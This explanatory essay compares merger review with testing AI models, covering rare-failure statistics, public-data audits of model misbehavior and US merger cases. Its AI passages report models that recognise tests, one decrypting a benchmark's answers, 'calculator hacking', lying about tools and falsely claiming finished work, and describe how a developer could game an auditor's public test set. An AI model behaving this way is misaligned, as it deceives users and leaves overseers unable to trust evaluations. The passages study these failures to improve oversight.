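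So a test that a model recognises can produce false alarms as well as misses, and a developer can't correct for this by assuming that real behaviour will be a little worse. A model's awareness of being tested can also distort tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. A high score obtained that way would be weak evidence of how well the model searches.

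### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Deployment simulation mostly measures things that happen often enough to count. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations and a developer simulates one million. The chance that a single conversation does not contain the failure is 1 − 1/10,000,000, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

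The simulation has a roughly 90% chance of finding nothing. If 100 million conversations take place after release, the failure will occur about ten times. To have a 95% chance of seeing it in advance, the developer would have to simulate about 30 million conversations.

A developer that finds no cases of a failure in a million conversations can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. That would be an excellent result for rude replies, but if the failure could kill someone, it would still allow up to 300 cases in 100 million conversations.

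Finding one case isn't much more informative about the rate. A single case in a million conversations is consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has similar limits. Williams and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.4 introduced no new kind of misaligned behavior at a rate above about 1 in 35,000. A behavior at that rate would occur about 20 times in their 700,000 real conversations, and they assumed the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. They have little evidence for that assumption. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, but the researchers ran that check after they knew about the problem, and calculator hacking was fairly common.

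A developer can improve its chances of finding a rare failure by replaying more of the conversations that seem risky. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, but only in those about chemistry, which make up 1% of the total. The failure then occurs once in 100,000 chemistry conversations, so a million simulated ones should contain about ten cases. The developer divides the measured rate by 100 to get the rate for all conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest this as a next step, but it works only if the developer correctly guesses which conversations are risky, and it doesn't help with a failure that depends on an ability the old model lacked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures of a long-running model that the company's existing tests had not caught.

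An average failure rate can also mislead when someone is trying to cause the failure. An attacker may be able to exploit a weakness every time, even if ordinary users run into it only once in ten million conversations, so developers still need tests in which people try to make a model fail. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists such adversarial audits alongside fixed tests, monitoring and deployment simulation.

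### Why most warnings about rare harms are wrong

Even a good test gives mostly false warnings when the harm it looks for is rare. Suppose a test of AI models had the same error rates as the 2010 merger thresholds in Wohlleben and Bernardini's simulations, 14.5% false alarms and 2.7% misses, and that every model was either harmful or harmless. The share of its warnings that are right depends on *p*, the share of models that are harmful:

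Share of warnings that are right = 0.973 × p ÷ (0.973 × p + 0.145 × (1 − p))

If half of the models are harmful, this is 0.4865 ÷ (0.4865 + 0.0725), or 87%. If one in a hundred is harmful, it is 0.00973 ÷ (0.00973 + 0.14355), or about 6%. The table gives the same calculation for 10,000 models.

| Share of models that are harmful | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
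|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,865 | 725 | 87% |
| 10% | 973 | 1,305 | 43% |
| 1% | 97 | 1,436 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,449 | 0.7% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. When harm is rare, there are so many harmless models that false alarms on even a small percentage of them outnumber the harmful models. If one model in a hundred is harmful, the test would need a false alarm rate of about 0.15%, roughly a hundredth of the original, for 87% of its warnings to be right.

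Further testing is often a cheaper way to raise the share of failing models that are harmful. If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, 31% of the models that fail both will be harmful. A third such test would raise that share to 75%. Merger agencies similarly use a quick screen to choose cases for a long investigation. But tests of AI models may share their mistakes. If a model classifies all three tests as artificial, it may behave in the same unusual way on each, and failing the third would add little evidence that it is harmful.

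A warning that is right only 6% of the time can still justify a delay. If delaying a model for a month costs $10 million and releasing a harmful one would cost $1 billion, a 6% chance of harm has an expected cost of $60 million. If the harm would cost only $50 million, the expected cost is $3 million, and the same warning would not justify the delay. To do either calculation, the developer has to know roughly how common harmful models are, and for the worst harms nobody has a record from which to estimate that.

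Forecasts of a single catastrophic event are harder to score than forecasts of everyday misbehavior. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a major AI-assisted attack at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. The probability of ten years without an attack is about 90% if the first expert is right and 60% if the second is, so an attack-free decade would favor the first expert by odds of only about 1.5 to 1. OpenAI could learn more about its forecasts from two weeks of ChatGPT conversations, because lying about tools and fabricating facts happen thousands of times in a sample that size. Predicting those well would still be weak evidence that the company can predict an attack.

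## What firms know and reviewers do not

OpenAI could replay hundreds of thousands of private conversations because it had records that an outside tester would not have. Merger agencies similarly lack information that the companies they review have. A company may know its costs when the agency doesn't, and it may change its behavior before the review to influence the result. It also chooses which deals to propose, so the agency sees an unrepresentative sample even if every company is honest. Demanding documents can reveal hidden costs and sometimes deliberate deception, but it doesn't make the sample more representative.

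### Costs that an agency has to infer

*Merger Review Under Asymmetric Information* (Langinier and RayChaudhuri, 2025) models an authority that has imperfect information about firms' costs. In the model, any firm in the market, including one outside the merger, can sway the authority's decision by changing how much it produces beforehand. A working paper with the same title (Langinier and Ray Chaudhuri, 2024) lists Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities, among its subjects.

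Suppose, for example, that three firms sell the same product, and its price in dollars is 100 minus their total sales in thousands of units. Each firm has a unit cost of $60. If each firm chooses its most profitable output, it sells 10,000 units at $70 and earns $10 on each. With this demand curve, a firm's most profitable output in thousands always equals its margin in dollars, so an authority that sees the price and each firm's sales can work out each firm's unit cost.

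Two of the firms plan a merger that would cut their unit cost by $8. In this market, such a merger lowers the price only if the saving is larger than the margin, which is $10, so the price would rise to $70.67.

To hide this, the two firms each cut their sales to 7,500 units before they file. The third firm expands to 12,500, and the price settles at $72.50. An authority that takes these figures at face value will conclude that the merging firms earn only $7.50 a unit, so a saving of $8 should bring the price down. Holding back output reduces each merging firm's profit by about 6%, but the merger then raises their joint profit by almost three-quarters.

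The trick could also fool a researcher doing a merger retrospective. Customers pay $70.67 after the merger, about 1% more than the $70 they would have paid if the firms had never planned to merge. But the price just before the merger is $72.50, so the merger appears to cut the price by 2.5%. The researcher would have to go back to the period before the firms cut their output to notice the increase.

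The third firm earns more when a merger raises the market price and less when a merger lowers it, so it has its own reason to press the authority to approve harmful mergers and block good ones.

An authority that knows about these incentives won't take output at face value. Langinier and RayChaudhuri assume that it uses Bayes' rule, considering how likely each type of firm would be to produce the output it observes. They find that the authority still makes mistakes. It is more likely to allow a harmful merger when the cost savings are larger, and more likely to reject a good one when they are smaller.

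As a simpler example, suppose the margin in the invented market is either $6 or $10, with equal probability, and the firms' output doesn't indicate which. A merger changes the price by a third of the difference between the margin and the saving.

| Saving per unit | Price change if margin is $6 | Price change if margin is $10 | Average | Best decision | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
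| $9 | −$1.00 | +$0.33 | −$0.33 | Allow | Miss |
| $7 | −$0.33 | +$1.00 | +$0.33 | Block | False alarm |

When the authority can't tell good mergers from bad ones, it has to judge them all by the average. Large savings make the average merger look good, so it allows them all, and every mistake is a miss, meaning a bad merger it allowed. In this example, each miss costs customers only 33 cents a unit.

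Real firms would find it hard to influence a review this way. Cutting output is expensive, customers may not come back, and emails about the plan could turn up in the investigation. An agency that can demand a company's accounts also has less need to infer the company's costs from its output.

### Savings that only the firms can estimate

Accounts show what a product costs now, but not how much a merger would save. *Strategic Merger Approvals Under Incomplete Information* (2022) models a case where the merging firms know the saving and the authority doesn't, but the authority can see how much they spent on their application. An expensive application could signal large savings if firms with small savings found it too costly to copy. But in some of the model's outcomes, firms with small savings apply too, and the authority approves every application.

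Most authorities respond by making the companies prove their savings. In *From Present Practice to Future Policy*, García Pabón, a competition expert at the OECD, explains that the companies have better access to the facts and are best placed to interpret them. Authorities commonly require that an independent expert be able to verify the claim from the same information. They also give less weight to documents a company wrote for the deal than to those it wrote in the normal course of business.

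García Pabón gives several reasons to be careful about assuming that a company had no large savings just because it failed to prove them. Savings are hard to quantify, the evidence may be confidential, and a company that argues too hard that its savings outweigh the harm may seem to admit that there is harm. Claims about savings rarely decide a case, and in most of the countries she discusses they never have.

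Until 2023, Canada had a more generous rule, which allowed an anticompetitive merger if its efficiency gains outweighed the harm. A tribunal weighed the harm that the competition bureau presented against the gains that the companies claimed. García Pabón reports that the bureau struggled to meet its legal burden, and Parliament repealed the rule. Canada's experience suggests that putting more of the burden on the side with less information doesn't make efficiency gains easier to judge.

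The UK authority took another approach when it cleared the merger of the mobile networks Vodafone and Three. The companies promised investments whose full benefits would take eight years to arrive, and the authority made the investment plan binding. A company that doubts its own promises should be less willing to accept such a condition. But the condition only guarantees the spending, so the authority still has to forecast the benefits.

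### Which deals companies propose

Even if every company told the truth, the deals that create the most market power would tend to bring the smallest savings. Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2026), in *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most Might Be the Least Likely*, show that this follows from how companies choose deals. A merger can raise profits through market power or lower costs. If market power alone makes a deal worthwhile, the companies will go ahead even if it brings hardly any savings.

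Suppose a deal costs $10 million to arrange. Market power and cost savings would each add $0, $5 million or $10 million to profits. All nine combinations are equally common among possible deals, so savings average $5 million at every level of market power. Companies propose only the deals that would add at least $10 million to profits before the cost of arranging them.

| Gain from market power | Savings in the deals proposed | Average savings |
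|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $5 million | $5 million or $10 million | $7.5 million |
| $10 million | $0, $5 million or $10 million | $5 million |

The agency sees only the deals that firms propose. Among these, the deals that need the largest savings to protect customers have the smallest savings, even though needed and actual savings were unrelated before firms chose which deals to propose.

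In the simplest version of Metcalfe and colleagues' model, market power (*M*) and cost savings (*C*) are independent and follow a standard bell curve across all potential mergers. Companies propose a merger if *M* + *C* is at least *K*, the hurdle. The average saving among proposed mergers with market power *m* is then:

E[C | M = m, proposed] = φ(K − m) ÷ (1 − Φ(K − m))

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. With a hurdle of 1, the average saving is 1.53 standard deviations when market power is zero, 0.80 when it is 1, and 0.29 when it is 2.

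The result holds whenever market power and savings both raise profits and are independent across potential mergers, even if they don't follow bell curves. It can also hold when potential mergers with more market power tend to have larger savings. If both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.3 among all potential mergers, and the hurdle is again 1, the formula in the paper gives a correlation of about −0.37 among the proposed ones.

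This can happen even if companies don't know the effects of their own merger, as long as they are about equally unsure about every deal. If some deals are much riskier than others, and a company gains more from a good surprise than it loses from a bad one, the pattern can weaken or reverse. Metcalfe and colleagues also find that companies with already high markups give more weight to market power when they choose deals.

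An agency should start by expecting small savings from a merger that would create a lot of market power. The theory can't be used to calculate how small, because nobody has measured the hurdle or the mix of potential mergers.

At least one finding seems to point the other way. In the draft of the consumer goods study, prices rose somewhat less after mergers in highly concentrated markets, perhaps because companies expected the agencies to object to risky deals without large savings. In the nine-deal example, if the agency blocked every deal whose market power exceeded its savings, only the deal with $10 million of savings would survive in the bottom row, and the row's average savings would rise from $5 million to $10 million. But the agency would have to be able to recognise real savings. Metcalfe and colleagues accept that the choice of deals would matter little if agencies could do that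 reliably.

They also warn that making all mergers more expensive to propose could backfire, because a higher hurdle strengthens the negative correlation between savings and market power. In their simplest model, raising the hurdle from 1 to 2 moves the correlation from about −0.62 to −0.73. But the average savings of proposed mergers also rise, from 0.92 to 1.32 standard deviations, and their average market power rises by the same amount. For a merger with market power of 2, the expected saving rises from 0.29 to 0.80. So the stronger correlation doesn't make the typical proposed merger worse relative to its benefits. A better objection to the higher hurdle is that companies would propose only 8% of potential mergers instead of 24%, dropping some good ones.

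A burden that falls mainly on harmful deals should work better than one that falls on every deal. Cosnita-Langlais and Tropeano (2019) compared review before a merger with review afterwards in a theoretical model. They found that later review improves the mix of proposed mergers by deterring the most anticompetitive ones, although it could make the evidence that companies provide better or worse.

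The same selection could affect AI products. A companion chatbot might make money because it is useful or because it encourages people to depend on it. If a developer releases the products that meet a profit target and drops the rest, the released products that encourage the most dependence will tend to be the least useful, even if usefulness and dependence were unrelated across all the products it considered. This is only a theoretical prediction, but someone could test it with a developer's records of the products it dropped.

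### Do firms' own forecasts look biased?

The European simulations that Andrews and Ormosi reviewed, which contain nearly 1,000 price predictions, showed no consistent bias toward low forecasts from companies, even though a company that wants approval has a reason to submit one. The two sides' forecasts tended to converge when both estimated demand from data.

Companies can also withhold a simulation that makes their deal look bad, which should lower the average of their submitted forecasts, so the result is more surprising. One possible explanation is that the Commission can examine a simulation and challenge implausible assumptions. An analyst who has to fit a demand model to detailed sales data also has less freedom than one who picks numbers to match a few known facts. According to Andrews and Ormosi, the two sides disagreed most often about the choice of model, its assumptions and its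 input data.

The 1,000 predictions are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent predictions would be. Andrews and Ormosi count 22 models in 16 decisions in the later version of their paper, which means many of the predictions must come from the same model and share its mistakes. A comparison across cases could also hide a downward bias in companies' predictions if companies tended to submit simulations for riskier mergers than the Commission did.

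Private information probably matters least in demand simulations, because an agency can often get the same sales data as the company. The agency has much more trouble checking whether managers will close a factory or drop a brand. The European result is therefore a reason to take companies' demand estimates seriously, but it is little evidence about their promised savings.

### Deals that nobody has to report

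An agency can't question a company about a deal it hasn't heard of. This appears to be a real gap, since drug acquisitions clustered just below the US notification threshold and hospitals did not have to report roughly half of their flagged mergers. The agencies can still challenge an unreported merger, but they have to learn about it some other way, often after it has closed.

A series of small deals can also concentrate a market. Suppose ten clinics each have 5% of a city's patients, and one of them buys the other nine for $50 million each. No single purchase is large enough to report. The first adds only 50 points to the HHI, which is below the level at which the agencies presume harm. By the end, the buyer has half the market, and the nine purchases have added 2,250 points.

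In January 2025 the French competition authority proposed three options for deals below its notification thresholds. It could gain the power to call in particular deals for review, require companies that already have market power to report more of their deals, or rely on enforcement after the event. ICLE (2025) objected that every system misses some harmful mergers, and that this alone can't justify changing the rules. The authority had earlier rejected thresholds based on a deal's value or on market share, partly because they would create uncertainty and cost.

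In a wider critique of tougher merger rules, ICLE argues that there is little evidence that mergers systematically harm consumers. The average effect on US consumer goods prices was close to zero, but that average hides some large rises, and a reporting rule is useful if it helps an agency find them. ICLE makes a stronger point when it asks how many extra harmless deals an agency would have to read about to find each harmful one. No one has the data to answer that for deals that companies never report.

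Some kinds of deals fall outside the notification law whatever their size. In a "license-and-hire" deal, one company hires another's key staff and pays for a nonexclusive license to its technology, without buying the company. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal have suggested that some of these deals may be designed to avoid review. In comments to the US agencies, ICLE (2026) replies that hiring people isn't an acquisition, and that the agencies can still sue if a deal removes a competitor in effect. A start-up that has lost its main researchers may stop competing even if it still exists and can license its technology to others, so a rule based on legal form can miss the loss of a competitor.

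### The power to demand documents

When companies do have to report a deal, the information they must send with the first filing is in dispute. In February 2025 the US agencies introduced a longer form, on which companies had to explain each reason for the deal, describe any supply relationships between them, and name officers and directors who also held positions at competitors. The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and in February 2026 a federal court in Texas threw the form out because the agencies had not shown that its benefits outweighed its costs. In March an appeals court refused to keep the form in force during the appeal.

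The agencies went back to the old form, although companies may still use the longer one. In a statement that month, the FTC (2026) called the nearly 50-year-old form insufficient for reviewing modern mergers. It said it was considering a new rule whatever happened in court, and asked for public comments. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) reports that the appeals court has paused the case until 31 December 2026 while the FTC reads the comments.

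ICLE opposes most of the longer form, though it would keep the question about officers and directors. It points out that from 2004 to 2024 the agencies issued second requests for an average of 2.7% of reported deals. A universal requirement therefore burdens about 97 companies for every three whose deals get a closer look. ICLE also says the agencies haven't named any harmful merger that they missed with the old form and would have caught with the longer one.

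The 2.7% figure is a poor measure of the form's value, because any harmful merger that agencies overlook under the old form will be among the 97% that get no second request. Prices rose by about 9% after the hospital mergers that the agencies cleared early, which is evidence that some screening under the old form went wrong. But nobody has shown that a page about the companies' reasons for merging would have corrected those mistakes, and the FTC's reliance on patient switching is a more likely cause.

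Suppose the longer form cost each of 2,000 filers an extra $40,000, or $80 million a year in total. Preventing one merger from raising prices by 5% in a market with annual sales of $1.6 billion would save customers the same amount in one year. The form would easily justify its cost if it caught several such mergers a year, but it would be a waste if it caught none. To estimate how many it would catch, the agencies could have staff screen a sample of past filings with and without the extra answers.

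Although the agencies have lost the longer form, they can still ask for the same information in a voluntary access letter during the first 30 days, as the National Law Review notes, and demand it in a second request if they investigate further. The Department of Justice has also announced a narrower, targeted second request, according to Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*.

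A second request is hard to ignore, because the companies can't legally close their deal until they have complied and waited. The uniform suppliers Cintas and UniFirst both certified that they had substantially complied, and two months later, on 2 December 2026, the FTC and several states sued to block their $5.5 billion merger. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) also describes a proposed $250 million penalty for the investment firm KKR over alleged violations of the filing rules.

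A merging company's documents can contain its own forecast. JetBlue assumed fare increases of 30% in its financial model, and that model became one of the arguments against its purchase of Spirit. Authorities prefer documents written before anyone had planned the deal, because a company that expects its files to end up in court may write them more carefully.

### An outside auditor with public conversations

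An outsider who wants to forecast how often an AI model will misbehave can't use a developer's private user conversations. To test how much this matters, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated deployment simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to share their chats.

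Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had each of five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply. They used an AI grader to check the replies for 19 kinds of misbehavior, then compared the results with the rates in real use, which they estimated from at least about 200,000 private conversations per model.

OpenAI reports that forecasts from WildChat, a public dataset, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, an average error would put the public forecast at about 24 or 4, and the private one at about 18 or 6. This loss of accuracy is surprisingly small, given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old, about two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

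Rankings based on the public data were also partly accurate. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each kind of misbehavior, once using WildChat and once using data from real use, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. With WildChat, they also found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. An auditor with only public data could therefore often, but not always, tell which of two models is more likely to have a particular problem.

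The auditor would do much worse on behaviors connected with tools and long tasks. For six of these, including lying about tools, fabricating facts and claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that difference, since 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of 11. Even so, an outside check would be most useful for these behaviors, because lying about tools roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and developers increasingly sell models that do long tasks by themselves.

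Outsiders usually can't read a model's written reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error across the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. (These figures are higher than 2.44 partly because they cover a different set of models.) The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. A confident reply reads the same whether or not the reasoning behind it expressed doubt, so an auditor needs to see the reasoning to tell the difference.

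The test overstates in some ways how well a real auditor would do. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with OpenAI's full safety system, used the company's list of misbehaviors, and could check their forecasts against private data. An outside auditor would need access to the new model before release, preferably with the same safety system. It would also need the developer to publish the actual rates of misbehavior afterwards to learn how accurate its forecasts were.

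A public test set also lets a developer do what the firms in Langinier and RayChaudhuri's model do with their output. A developer that knows an auditor will use WildChat could train its model on those conversations. If the training halved misbehavior on those conversations and changed nothing elsewhere, the auditor's forecast would be half what it should be. This could also happen by accident, because the conversations are public and could end up in the developer's training data.

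Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers help build newer public collections, with users' consent, and check them against private data. An auditor could also write its own grader and have the developer run it on private conversations and return only the totals. That would protect users' privacy and use representative data, but the auditor would have to trust the developer to run the grader properly or be able to inspect the system.

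Companies can't share their users' chats with each other, but public conversations make it possible to compare their models. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked an OpenAI model to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages invented conversations to provoke dangerous behavior. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why. Both methods may detect serious misalignment, or both may mostly measure how well a model follows instructions and avoids ordinary mistakes. They also worry that an OpenAI grader might favor OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model, o3, hardly changed the ranking, but a grader from a different company would have been a better check.

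### What governments can demand from AI developers

Government testers have mostly depended on developers' consent. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to US government oversight of new AI models, according to a headline from the antitrust news service CPI. A developer that agrees to a test can usually negotiate what the testers see and how long they have, but a merging company that receives a second request is legally required to answer it.

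The European Union's AI Act comes closer to merger control. As adopted in 2024, it requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes a set amount of training computation. Developers of such models must test them, including adversarially, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, obtain access to the model and evaluate it. But a threshold based on computation has the same weakness as one based on a deal's price, because a more efficiently trained model could fall below it and be just as dangerous.

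California's law on frontier AI, signed in 2025, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law doesn't give the state power to test a model before release.

An AI tester with access to a model has one advantage over a merger agency: it can produce new evidence instead of relying on old documents. It can ask the model many questions that the developer never thought of. But neither the European nor the Californian law makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so a developer that answers requests slowly can release its model in the meantime. Merging companies have a strong reason to answer a second request quickly, because they can't close the deal until they do.

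## Undoing mergers after completion

Once two companies have merged, an agency can no longer delay the merger while it waits for documents, but it can see what they charge. American law lets the agencies challenge a completed merger, even one they have already cleared. If they could cheaply undo every harmful merger, customers would pay higher prices for only a year or two when an agency failed to predict the harm, and accurate forecasts would matter much less.

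### When it pays to wait and see

*Ex ante or ex post competition policy?* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2011) models an agency that doesn't know whether a merger will be good or bad. The agency can block the merger now, or it can allow it, watch what happens and make the company undo it if it proves harmful. Waiting gives the agency better information, but customers bear any harm in the meantime, and separating the firms again is expensive.

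As an invented example, suppose a merger would last ten years and is equally likely to benefit society by $20 million a year or to cost it $30 million a year. On average it loses $5 million a year, so an agency that could decide only once should block it. But suppose the agency would learn the truth after one year and could then undo a bad merger at a cost of *k* million dollars. The expected result of allowing the merger, in millions of dollars, is:

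½ × (10 × 20) + ½ × (−30 − k) = 85 − k/2

Blocking the merger has a value of zero, so waiting is better than blocking if undoing the merger costs less than $170 million. A year later, the first year's harm is already done, so the agency instead compares the cost of undoing the merger with the $270 million of harm still to come over the next nine years.

| Cost of undoing the merger | What the agency does with a bad merger after a year | Expected result of waiting | Best decision at the start |
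|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Undoes it | +$60 million | Wait |
| $200 million | Undoes it | −$15 million | Block |
| $300 million | Leaves it alone | −$50 million | Block |

In the second row, the agency is right to undo the bad merger, but it should have blocked the merger in the first place. So a successful break-up doesn't prove that waiting was a good policy. Waiting is also less attractive when evidence arrives slowly. If the evidence took four years to arrive, waiting would be better only if undoing the merger cost less than $80 million.

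For a given average effect, waiting until after completion to judge mergers is more valuable when their possible effects vary more, because the agency can keep the good mergers and undo the bad ones. The price effects of consumer goods mergers vary widely, which favors later review if undoing a merger is inexpensive enough.

Companies will also react to the threat of a later review, as Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) show with a fuller model in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*. They may give up mergers that would have been good on average. Suppose a company's rivals are equally likely to stay strong or weaken after a merger. The merger would earn the company $2 million a year, or $20 million in total, if they stay strong, and $15 million a year if they weaken. The agency would undo the merger only if they weaken, which is the outcome the company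 hopes for. If undoing it after a year would cost the company $60 million, the company's expected result is ½ × 20 + ½ × (15 − 60), a loss of $12.5 million, so it won't merge. The agency might do better to promise not to review the merger again.

A merged company might also keep its prices low while it thinks the agency is watching. Customers benefit, but the agency can't tell from those prices whether the merger gave the company market power. A merger retrospective based on the first year's prices would be misleading for the same reason.

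The company can also make itself harder to break up. In the example, raising the cost of undoing the merger from $200 million to $280 million would keep a harmful merger from being undone. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point to Facebook, which began integrating WhatsApp's systems with its own. Integration can improve a product too, so an agency can't treat it as a sign of bad faith.

Lawsuits by injured customers are another form of later review. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares making companies pay for harm after it happens with regulating them beforehand. He argues that the choice depends on whether the companies or the regulator know more about the risk, whether the companies could pay for all the harm, whether the victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. In mergers, the companies usually know more than the agency, which favors liability,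 but few shoppers will sue over a price rise of a few percent, which favors regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

### Four attempts to undo a merger

The American record includes a few well-documented attempts at later review, and all of them took years.

| Merger | Completed | Challenged | Position in late 2026 |
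|---|---|---|---|
| Evanston Northwestern and Highland Park hospitals | 2000 | 2004 | Left together by a 2008 order |
| JELD-WEN and CMI (door parts) | 2012 | 2016 | Plant sold in January 2025 |
| Facebook with Instagram and WhatsApp | 2012 and 2014 | 2020 | Meta won in November 2025; FTC appeal pending |
| Live Nation and Ticketmaster | 2010 | 2024 | Jury verdict for the states; break-up trial due in February 2027 |

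Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, a hospital system north of Chicago, bought nearby Highland Park Hospital at a time when the federal agencies had almost stopped challenging hospital mergers. According to Ottaviani and Wickelgren, the hospitals notified the agencies, which initially cleared the deal. The FTC studied the merger in its 2002 project on completed mergers and sued two years later. Even the hospital system's own economist found that its prices had risen 9% or 10% more than those of comparable hospitals. The system argued that it had been undercharging before the merger and had learned from Highland Park's contracts what insurers would pay. The FTC's commissioners rejected this argument, partly because executives had expected the merger to give them more bargaining power.

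The FTC measured the harm and won its case but left the merger in place. An administrative judge had ordered the hospital system to sell Highland Park. The commissioners instead told it to set up a separate team to negotiate Highland Park's contracts with insurers. They reasoned that a sale more than seven years after the merger would be costly and might endanger improvements such as Highland Park's new heart surgery program. But separate teams don't remove the owner's incentive to raise prices. If an insurer rejects Highland Park's terms, some of the insurer's patients will go to Evanston, and the same owner will still be paid.

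The second case began with a customer, Steves and Sons, a Texas company that makes interior doors from moulded panels called doorskins. It bought them from JELD-WEN, which also makes finished doors. When JELD-WEN bought CMI, the number of American doorskin makers fell from three to two. The Department of Justice investigated and let the deal close. Steves hadn't objected, because it had just signed a long-term supply contract with JELD-WEN that seemed to protect it. An agency that took Steves's silence as a sign that the merger was harmless would have been wrong.

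JELD-WEN then raised its prices while the cost of its materials fell, and the other remaining supplier said it would stop selling doorskins to independent door makers. When JELD-WEN gave notice that it would end the contract, Steves stood to lose its supply. Steves complained to the department, which looked at the merger again and took no action, so Steves sued. It won a jury trial in 2018. The judge ordered JELD-WEN to sell the Pennsylvania plant it had acquired with CMI, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2021.

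Shavell's considerations help explain why this lawsuit succeeded. Steves could see the prices and quality of the doorskins for itself, and it had enough at stake to pay for years of litigation. The court also had a distinct business to separate from JELD-WEN, because CMI's business was a single plant that still made the same product. Even so, JELD-WEN kept the plant for more than 12 years.

The Facebook deals show how a market can change before a court rules. The FTC let both purchases go ahead, and the European Commission also cleared the WhatsApp deal. The Commission had wrongly predicted that Facebook would find it technically difficult to combine the two services, partly because they identified users in different ways. Ottaviani and Wickelgren report that the Commission later fined Facebook for giving it inaccurate information, but said it had also considered the possibility that Facebook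 could match the users.

When the FTC sued Facebook in 2020, it relied partly on an old email in which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had written that "it is better to buy than compete". By the 2025 trial, the company, now called Meta, was competing with TikTok for people's time, and Judge James Boasberg ruled that it was not a monopoly. In its appeal brief, Meta says that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October 2026 the FTC was still pressing an appeals court to reinstate its case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

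Meta's victory doesn't show that the agencies were right to clear the deals. The judge had to decide whether Meta was a monopoly at the time of the trial, while a retrospective would test whether users and advertisers would have been better off in, say, 2015 if Instagram had stayed independent. If TikTok has since restored competition, the clearances may still have done years of harm that a break-up could no longer repair.

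Live Nation, a concert promoter, had just begun to compete with Ticketmaster in ticketing when the two companies agreed to merge. The Department of Justice foresaw the loss of competition and approved the merger on conditions. Ticketmaster had to license its software to a rival promoter, AEG, and sell a smaller ticketing business. The conditions also barred the merged company for ten years from punishing venues that used another ticket seller. In 2019, the department concluded that Live Nation had repeatedly violated this ban, but it extended the conditions instead of seeking a break-up. In 2024, the department and a group of states sued the company.

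A week into the trial, in March 2026, the department agreed to settle. Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster but sell 13 venues, cap Ticketmaster's main service fees at 15% at its own amphitheaters and limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years, according to *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026). The states continued the case and won, and the jury found that fans had overpaid by an average of $1.72 per ticket. As of 24 November, the judge had not decided whether to approve the federal settlement or whether to overturn the verdict. If the verdict stands, the states will ask for a break-up in February 2027, and appeals could last into 2028.

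The Justice Department says its Live Nation settlement will help artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. Speed is valuable after 16 years, but it doesn't justify giving up on a break-up, because the states can continue their case even if the judge approves the settlement.

It's also unclear how much the settlement would help. AEG estimates that Ticketmaster would keep control of about 6,500 of the 7,500 events held at major venues each year, according to ArtistDirect's *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement* (2026). AEG would gain from a tougher remedy, so its estimate needs checking. The settlement also relies, as the 2010 conditions did, on a promise not to retaliate against venues. SeatGeek, another ticket seller, testified that venues feared losing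 Live Nation's concerts if they switched from Ticketmaster, a fear the 2010 conditions were supposed to remove.

### How often a merger is undone

These cases are famous partly because they are unusual. *Confronting Consummated Mergers* (Kwoka and Valletti, 2026) counts 48 actions by the US agencies against completed mergers between 2001 and 2023, about two a year. Over much the same period, standard screening tools flagged more than 200 mergers among hospitals alone.

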